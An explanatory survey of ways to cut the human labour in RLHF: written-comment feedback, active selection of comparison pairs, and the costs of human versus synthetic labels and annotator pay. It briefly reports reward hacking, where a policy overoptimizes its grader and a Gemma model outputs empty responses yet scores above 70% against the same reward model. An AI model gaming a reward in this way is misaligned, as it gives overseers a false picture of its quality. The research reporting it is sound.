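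According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, but comparing responses is only part of their work. They also write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and work on tasks that are still difficult for the best models. Many new teams skip human preference labels and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Some of those reward models, including UltraFeedback's, were trained on human labels, so these teams may still depend on human preferences that others collected.

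## 2022 to 2026: feedback in words instead of choices

AI feedback and verifiable rewards reduce the number of labels people must supply. Another way to save labels is to ask people for comments instead of choices. An annotator can say in one sentence that a summary leaves out the poster's main question, a fault that might take many choices to find.

A written comment is not a number, so a trainer cannot put it into the Bradley-Terry loss or the policy gradient. The methods below all use a language model to turn the comment into better text or a better reward.

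### From a comment to a training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used comments to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. They worked with the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 summary project, in five steps:

1. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT writes a summary of a post.
2. A person comments on the summary.
3. InstructGPT receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revisions.
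4. A program converts the comment and each revision into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and keeps the revision whose embedding is most similar to the comment's.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write the kept revision when given only the post.

In one post, a woman felt uneasy about spending Mother's Day with her boyfriend's parents. InstructGPT's summary left out that the couple had not yet talked about a future together and that she could not be with her own mother that day. The commenter asked for both facts to be added, and the selected revision included them.

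Two of the researchers wrote all 100 comments. Another test used 100 new posts, for which one researcher ranked the summaries.

| Model | Wins against Reddit users' own summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 51% |

OpenAI had used 64,832 comparisons to beat summaries from the same source. But less than half of the improvement here came from the 100 comments. Fine-tuning on InstructGPT's first summaries, without any comments, already reached 44%. InstructGPT had itself learned from OpenAI's human labels. The comments added about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure.

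### Which models can use a comment

The method fails if the model cannot follow the comment. To test whether models could do this, Scheurer and colleagues gave them sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones, leaving the rest unchanged. GPT-3 models with about 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 1.0%, 1.1% and 8.7% of the time. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, could make real use of the instructions, and it got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time.

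Smaller models can learn to critique and revise answers. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon collected 1,000 critiques, each with a revised response that a person wrote to address it. They fine-tuned a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model on this data and used it to critique and revise ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 rated the revised answers better than the originals 56.6% of the time, and 65.9% after five rounds of revision.

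The annotators' rewritten responses may have contributed more than their critiques. When people compared versions of Falcon trained with and without the critiques, they preferred the version trained with them only 54% of the time. Most of the 2026 experiments below use models with just 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Five thousand comments and five thousand choices

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the summary experiment with up to 5,000 comments from hired annotators. For each post, the same annotator also chose between two other summaries and wrote an ideal one, so the team could compare three kinds of feedback. The comments averaged 20 tokens, or about 60 bits at 3 bits per token, compared with 0.36 bits for a choice, although many of those 60 bits reflect only the annotator's wording.

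Once the comments came from many people, the embedding rule did no better than picking a revision at random. The team instead asked InstructGPT whether each of five revisions had incorporated the comment and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Evaluators preferred that revision to a random one 56% of the time, while choosing the longest revision would have scored 65%.

The result from 100 comments did not replicate either. GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 revisions won 19.6% of comparisons with the annotators' ideal summaries, the same as GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 first summaries. InstructGPT without fine-tuning won 22.5%. The ideal summaries were much better than the Reddit users' own, which lowered every score, but that does not explain why the comments stopped helping. One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves, following instructions to describe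 how to improve the summary, whereas the hired annotators could comment as they liked.

The team trained a reward model on the choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries by InstructGPT. The table shows the results with 5,000 labels of each kind.

| Method | Human feedback | Wins against ideal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ideal summaries | 5,000 summaries | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 5,000 comments | 36.0% |
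| InstructGPT, best of 64 | 5,000 choices | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions, then best of 64 | 5,000 comments and 5,000 choices | 50.8% |

The choices therefore worked better than the same number of comments, although best-of-64 sampling takes far more computing each time someone uses the model. Combining the two worked best. This suggests that the model learned something from the comments that it did not learn from the choices, but the team did not try best-of-64 with a model fine-tuned without comments.

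InstructGPT also improved its summaries when the researchers told it to revise them without giving it a comment. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the first summaries 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions based on a comment. Anthropic had similarly found in its work on Constitutional AI that large models revised almost as well without a critique.

### Comments in reinforcement learning

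Fine-tuning on revisions still trains a model by imitation. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a prompt, receive a comment and answer again, with a reward for each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers often improved only the second. Users want a good first answer, so the team tried two ways of training the model to answer well without the comment.

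Self-distillation trains the model to give its second answer in response to the original prompt alone. Write $y_i$ for the first answers and $y_i'$ for the second ones. The advantage of a second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers:

$$A_i = R(x, y_i') - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j)$$

Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight second answers are correct after the comments. GRPO normally subtracts the average score of the second answers, which would make every advantage zero. Subtracting the average score of the first answers, 0.25, gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75.

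Feedback modelling adds a second training task, in which the model predicts the comment on its own answer. The model can then learn from each token of the comment even when the answer earned no reward. After training, it can also comment on its own answers and use those comments to revise them.

The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems it solved with its first answers or, for stories, a language model's rating of those answers from 1 to 10.

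| Task | Before training | GRPO without comments | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3% | 39% | 83% | 91% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath problems | 38% | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on puzzles and stories but smaller in mathematics, where the training and test problems differed more. The content of the comments mattered, because self-distillation did worse when the model was told only whether its answer was correct.

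However, a Qwen model wrote all of these comments, not people. It has 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the Llama model, so some of the gain may reflect its ability to solve the problems, which a human annotator might not match.

### An expert who cannot read every response

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two tasks that only an expert can judge. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. Stronger models took the place of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each response they judged and then scored it from 0 to 100.

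As a baseline, Ye and Benton used the expert's score for every response in reinforcement learning, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured the other methods by the share of this gain that each achieved:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{gain with the method}}{\text{gain with the expert's score for every response}}$$

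Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means a gain of about 14 points for stories or 6 for plans.

The cheaper methods used a grader built from the same model as the policy. The expert critiqued a sample of responses, and the researchers updated the grader and trained the policy against it. They then collected critiques of the policy's new responses and repeated the process. Anthropic and Meta had used the same kind of cycle to counter overoptimization.

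In-context methods changed only the grader's prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on about ten of the expert's critiques. Fine-tuning methods trained the grader to reproduce the critiques and scores.

| Grader | Task | Gap recovered | Responses the expert judged, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | Stories | 8% | Only those for checking progress |
| No expert feedback | Plans | 39% | Only those for checking progress |
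| Rubric in the prompt | Stories | 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Rubric in the prompt | Plans | 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | Plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For plans, the rubric did not improve the grader. Even for stories, the rubric method used most of the expert's judgements to choose between rubrics and detect overoptimization. Fine-tuning was much more effective, but it needed thousands of critiques up front, because training on only a few made the grader agree less with the expert.

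Ye and Benton also tested whether the written critiques mattered. They trained one grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as in their largest fine-tuning run for stories. The policy overoptimized against this grader within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on critiques without scores recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on the same amount of data with both. This is better evidence for written feedback than the ratios in the table, because it compares critiques with scores directly. But it comes from only one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model.

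### Gains per label and gains per hour

The table shows savings in the number of judgements, but a developer pays for people's time. If a method needs $k$ times fewer judgements and each one takes $t$ times as long, it reduces the hours of work by a factor of $k/t$.

Three projects measured how much extra time annotators need to give feedback in words. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) timed choices and written comments on short summaries. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports times for rating responses in conversations and then explaining the rating aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had annotators compare long answers about a document, mark passages they liked or disliked, and give reasons.

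| Study | Time for the choice or rating | Extra time for the words |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | 62 seconds | 183 seconds |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 56 to 57 seconds | 4.6 to 5.1 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds | 36 seconds |

At these rates, the 5,000 comments on summaries took about 250 hours. The 5,000 choices took about 85 hours and produced better summaries. Writing an ideal summary took 196 seconds, slightly longer than writing a comment, and fine-tuning on either gave nearly the same result.

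CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed only 9% more time to add words to their choices because they already had to read a difficult question and two long answers. The team had a Llama model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time and used each pair of successive versions as a preference pair. People rated a model trained on these pairs 169 Elo points above one trained on the annotators' choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. But the test had only 40 prompts, and the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points.

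If writing a comment takes three times as long as giving a score, Ye and Benton's 20-fold saving in judgements becomes a 7-fold saving in hours, and their 3-fold saving disappears. If it takes only 9% longer, the 20-fold saving is still 18-fold. Comments are therefore most promising for long or difficult responses, where annotators spend most of their time reading.

Even these figures do not measure savings over ordinary RLHF, which never needed a person to score every response.

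The total human work can also be large. Their smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 critiques. If a person needed ten minutes to read and critique a story, which is a guess, the critiques alone would take 500 hours.

### Comments from users

Some projects have paid for comments on a large scale. More than 7,000 annotators supplied feedback and edits for *HelpSteer3* (2025), part of a series of NVIDIA datasets. Three to five people commented on the responses in each task, and a separate group edited the responses based on those comments.

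Users of a chatbot write comments without being asked, for instance when they complain that an answer ignored their instructions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such follow-up messages. Let $o$ be the user's next message. The method gives each token of the earlier response the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

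This compares the probability the model gives the token with and without the user's reaction in its input. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the model gives the comma a probability of 0.8 without the objection and 0.1 with it, the comma's advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$. If "Yes" is equally likely either way, its advantage is zero, so the advantages identify which tokens led to the objection.

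The team trained models on 14,000 of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using no preference labels or reward model. This raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 37.9% to 46.1%. However, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

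## 2024 to 2026: choosing which comparisons to ask for

Trainers can save human time by choosing more carefully which responses people compare. A label teaches the reward model little if the model could already predict it. In active selection, the trainer therefore generates several candidate responses, looks for a pair whose outcome the reward model cannot predict, and asks an annotator to compare only that pair. The trainer then updates the reward model with the label before picking more pairs.

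### Disagreement and ties

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people will prefer one response to another because similar labels were evenly split, or because its training data included nothing like these responses. Another label helps only in the second case. To distinguish these cases, researchers train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random parameters. Training brings the models' predictions closer together on pairs similar to the labeled ones, but their predictions still differ on unfamiliar pairs.

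The table shows a made-up ensemble with four members.

| Pair | Each member's predicted chance that response A wins | Average | Variance | Expected information from a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good wordings | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two unfamiliar answers | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| A good answer and a bad one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |

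The last column uses a formula that Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, apply to preference labels. For $K$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average $\bar{p}$, the expected information is

$$h(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For the unfamiliar answers, this is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If the annotator chooses A, the members that predicted 90% become nine times as credible as those that predicted 10%, and the combined prediction rises from 50% to 82%. For the equally good wordings, a vote for A leaves the prediction at 50%.

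Choosing pairs by the average prediction alone can work when a prediction of 50% usually reflects a lack of information. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden scores and equal starting ratings. Pairing items with the most even predicted outcomes required fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing required more than 17,500 to recover the scores more accurately. But each item could appear in about 50 comparisons, while a response in RLHF often appears in only one. The simulation also involved no language model or annotators.

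### Early attempts

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the first test on human preferences for text, found no significant benefit from using an ensemble to choose comparisons, probably because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor.

Annotators work on large batches, and the reward model is not updated until a batch is complete. If a trainer fills the batch with the most uncertain pairs, many may be so similar that one label would have been enough for all of them. Melo and colleagues therefore also favoured prompts unlike those already chosen. On OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, this reduced the labels needed to train a preference model by 33% for Reddit posts and 68% for news. The team did not train a policy.

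*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger saving with simulated annotators. Google's Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten small reward models helped choose two of them. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro then chose between the two. When it judged the same pair twice, its choices matched only about 62% of the time.

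The best selection rule was double Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest. It then repeats this with other random members until it gets a different response, so both responses have some chance of being the best. With about 3,000 labels, this rule matched the results of 30,000 comparisons of randomly sampled responses. Choosing the pair with the highest variance worked well early on but later fell far behind. It may have requested labels for responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Gemini Nano did not change during the experiment. It wrote 100 responses per prompt, and the trained reward model picked one.

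Other researchers adapted active selection to DPO, with smaller gains:

- Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose pairs with a *large* predicted gap, because a confident mistake gives DPO its largest update. This raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average for models with about a billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeller.
- Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, requested labels only for pairs with a small predicted gap and let the model label the rest itself. With 32,000 requested labels, their model averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for DPO with all 62,000. When they dropped the confident pairs instead, the average was at most 58.5, so the benefit depended on the model's own labels.
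- Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, chose pairs whose effect on the policy's parameters would differ most from that of earlier pairs. With 50 labels per round from a reward model, this beat random selection. Muldrew and colleagues' rule sometimes did worse than random. The differences between methods tended to shrink for larger models and were likely to be small on noisy data.

### Four ways to collect labels

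In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined active selection with continuous training of the policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They put the label savings from earlier work at a factor of 2 to 5, although several of them had worked on the 2024 study that reported a factor of about 10 with a fixed language model.

The team started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. They tested four procedures, or arms.

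| Arm | Who writes the responses | Which two responses the labeller compares | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random ones | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Two random ones | Every 25,600 labels, starting again from the original parameters |
| Online | The current policy | Two random ones out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
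| Information-directed | The current policy | The most uncertain pair out of 16 | After every 64 labels |

The periodic arm resembles Anthropic's weekly cycle. Shorter periods work better, but each period requires training new models. The online arm avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch. The team also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does. This beat the offline arm but was clearly worse than online training with a reward model.

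### The most uncertain of 120 pairs

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. In the information-directed arm, each of the 100 members of an ensemble predicts the outcome of every pair, and the trainer requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

Training 100 separate reward models with 9 billion parameters each would take far too much computation. The members therefore share one large model and differ only in small networks on top of it, which add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, one trained on the labels and one that keeps its initial random parameters. The fixed network gives each member a different initial prediction. Training on the labels reduces these differences where there is relevant data, but elsewhere the members' predictions continue to differ.

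One of the paper's example prompts asks for a comment's sentiment, positive or negative, without reasons. The comment says about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce, celery and melons. The table shows the most and least uncertain pairs among 16 responses, before the reward model had been trained on any labels.

| Pair | First response | Second response | What a label could teach |
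|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | "Positive." | "Positive sentiment." | Almost nothing, because both give the same answer |
| Highest variance | "positive" | "Neutral." | Which answer people consider right |

After each update to the reward model, the policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses as well as on these uncertain pairs. It then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and learns from the best and worst response to each prompt, without new labels.

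The information-directed arm takes more computation per label because it generates about 32 responses for each one, compared with four in the offline arm. But if it needs only 20,000 labels instead of 200,000, it generates fewer responses overall, about 640,000 instead of 800,000.

### The affirmative nudge

During online training, the policy's win rate collapsed after some number of batches. Returning to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate could have stopped this, but both led to worse final results. The team instead solved the problem by adding a small positive constant $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to each reinforcement signal.

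For responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the main part of the policy update for $y$ is

$$\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins. The trainer applies the same formula to $y'$. Suppose the reward model predicts 73% for $y$. Without the nudge, the signals are $+0.23$ for $y$ and $-0.23$ for $y'$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen only for illustration, they become $+0.28$ and $-0.18$. Training still favours the better response, but pushes it up more strongly than it pushes the worse one down.

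Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. According to the earlier derivation for baselines, adding a constant to every reward should not change the average update if the responses are random samples from the policy. These responses were not, because the model sampled each token from only the five most probable. The nudge would therefore make those five tokens more likely at the expense of the rest of the vocabulary, which might stop the policy from drifting towards strange text.

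The algorithm also constrains the policy less than ordinary RLHF does. Its KL penalty compares the policy with a running average of the policy's recent parameters, not with the frozen starting model, so the policy can gradually move far from where it started.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold gain

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Both win rates were measured against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

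The tenfold figure compares the best arm with the weakest one. The periodic and online arms also did much better than the offline arm, so part of the gain comes from newer responses, continuous updates and the nudge. Comparing the information-directed arm with the online arm is the fairest test of active selection, since both sample 16 responses and update after every 64 labels. The paper plots both curves but does not state the gain as a multiple.

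The widely quoted gain of 1,000 times is a projection. The team fitted the following curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed arms, where $n$ is the number of labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. To match the win rate that the information-directed arm reaches with $n$ labels, the offline arm needs a number of labels proportional to $n^k$, where $k$ is the information-directed arm's $b$ divided by the offline arm's. A 10-fold gain in label efficiency at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at 1 million imply that $k$ is about 2.18. The projection is sensitive to $k$.

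| Ratio $k$ | Offline labels needed to match 1 million chosen ones | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |

The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 study, every curve seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. A multiple can also be large because the baseline is poor, and no developer would buy a billion labels on the responses of a model it had long since improved.

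### A model in place of annotators

In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labellers and provided every label. Google had trained it on real human feedback. It was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so its preferences were probably too complex for the policy's reward model to copy exactly. But the same simulator also determined the final win rates, so an arm that learned the simulator's quirks faster would score better even if people did not prefer its responses.

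Lee and colleagues give an extreme example of this danger in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on labels from a safety reward model and judged it with the same reward model. The Gemma model eventually gave empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Such a collapse is less likely with a stronger judge, and the team saw nothing similar with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model.

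The Gemini simulator also chooses randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula that the policy's reward model assumes. But human annotators misread instructions and rely on the same shortcuts, as in OpenAI's 2019 summary experiment.

People are also slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to wait for its last label. If each round took 30 minutes, roughly the time limit for annotators in 2019, annotation would take six and a half days around the clock. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that such delays, along with unreliable answers, may explain why so many studies simulate feedback.

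Other laboratories would find it hard to check the result. Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to provide enough detail to reproduce it. They used prompts from an internal collection and do not report the size of the nudge. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published replication and no trial of the full method with human annotators.

### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Following Muldrew and colleagues, they first selected prompts where the policy's responses were least predictable, then pairs with a large predicted gap between the two responses.

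On harmlessness prompts, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters won about 61% of comparisons whether it was trained with random or active selection, when the 8-billion-parameter reward model was the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the model won 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

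Active selection did help the smallest Gemma model avoid collapse. With one weak judge, the model's average score on general benchmarks fell 12 points after training on random pairs, but less than half a point with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They did not test ensemble disagreement, so their results do not directly contradict DeepMind's.

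*ActiveUltraFeedback* did test it. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's gains are averages over four benchmarks, while the reward model's are from one.

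| How the pair was chosen | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest ensemble uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response, always preferred to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. The reward model scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the noise. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality between the two responses produced a much better policy, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs were more useful than 60,000 random ones. The best policy came from pairs that needed no judge, because the larger model's response was always labeled as the better one.

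These results make sense for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pair. If both responses are similarly good, the policy has little to learn from the contrast between them, even if the label is informative about people's preferences. DeepMind's algorithm instead requests labels for uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then uses that model to find high- and low-scoring responses for training the policy. This may be why choosing uncertain pairs helped in DeepMind's experiment but not with DPO.

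## 2025 and 2026: what human feedback costs and who can afford it

Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but the price of each label depends heavily on whether it comes from a person or a language model. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same budget buys from each. It priced a human-labelled example at $1.30. A synthetic example, for which one model writes the text and another judges it, cost about 1 cent for conversations and 2 cents for summaries. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations.

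### The same budget spent on people or on models

The team, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained three openly available base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

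The main human data for helpfulness came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, and that for summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and Reddit-style posts in the role of randomly chosen characters, with two candidate responses to each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each pair 32 times, and the majority decided the label. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in human test data.

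Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on helpfulness and the first $100 spent on summaries. Beyond that, spending more made little difference and sometimes made results worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

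Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data stayed close to their untrained level. With $13,000 of data, or 10,000 examples, Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The team tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up with synthetic data well below $13,000.

On summaries, human data never caught up. For Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, small amounts of it were harmful:

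| Human comparisons of summaries | Cost at $1.30 each | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data nearly always gave a worse average result than spending it all on the better source. Synthetic examples are so cheap that 10% of a helpfulness budget buys 14 of them for every human example bought with the rest, so the team tested splits of $13,000 with 95% to 99% going to human data. With mixed data, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. The experiment did not test whether a few human labels on carefully chosen examples would help more.

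### Limits of the comparison

Every win rate is based on a language model's judgments. To check those judgments, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task themselves. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries, and the model's judgments matched theirs about as often. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points.

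The low agreement on summaries matters because human data did worst there. The judging model was instructed to favour concise summaries, while OpenAI's annotators in 2020 tended to prefer longer ones. Models trained on those annotators' choices wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data. Some of the gap in results between human and synthetic data may therefore reflect the different preferences of the annotators and the judging model.

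The two kinds of data also differed in where their responses came from. The synthetic ones came from a recent model that had already gone through SFT, whereas many of the human-labelled summaries came from models built in 2020. Since SFT imitates the preferred responses, the newer model's better writing could have helped as much as the cheaper judging. Lee and colleagues had avoided this problem by having people and a model label the same pairs, and the results were about equal.

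The synthetic price could fall further. The team spent $1,068 on synthetic conversations, including $1,053 on judging each pair 32 times. A single judgement matched the majority 92% of the time, and using just one would cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent.

The price of human feedback is the least certain number. Banerjee and colleagues took it from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful replies from a model. Their conclusions held for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, but a HelpSteer3 example averages 1,052 tokens, or roughly 790 words. Reading one at 240 words per minute takes 3.3 minutes, which costs 82 cents at $15 an hour. At an expert's rate, the reading alone would cost more than $1.30.

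### Pay for generalists and experts

In the United States, $15 an hour is a typical wage for general data work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median of $15 among 160 workers, with 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for the time when none were available. A quarter relied on public assistance. Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters", according to Guardian reporting quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

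Pay elsewhere can be much lower. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the AFP news agency, describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents per task. It also reports advertised pay of $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or programming in Spanish.

In the most sought-after professions, recruiters offer attorneys up to $400 an hour, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But on December 4, 2026, the typical advertised rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

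The table shows what these wages would mean for preference labels if each judgement took five minutes, which is a guess.

| Annotator | Hourly pay | One judgement | 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data worker, median | $15 | $1.25 | $12,500 |
| Biologist or Malay speaker | $30 to $50 | $2.50 to $4.17 | $25,000 to $42,000 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Up to $10 | Up to $100,000 |
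| Physicist | $170 | $14 | $142,000 |
| Attorney | Up to $400 | Up to $33 | Up to $333,000 |

The developer pays more than the expert earns. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay Mercor, a large supplier of experts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Even without that markup, $13,000 would buy only about 920 judgements from physicists. In the fixed-budget study, 769 examples were too few to clearly improve helpfulness.

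Platforms treat even experts who earn $150 an hour or more as expendable, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, reports that workers' pay is cut for overtime. Dawn reports that workers in US lawsuits have accused Scale AI of withholding pay and exposing them to traumatic conversations without adequate safeguards. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop.

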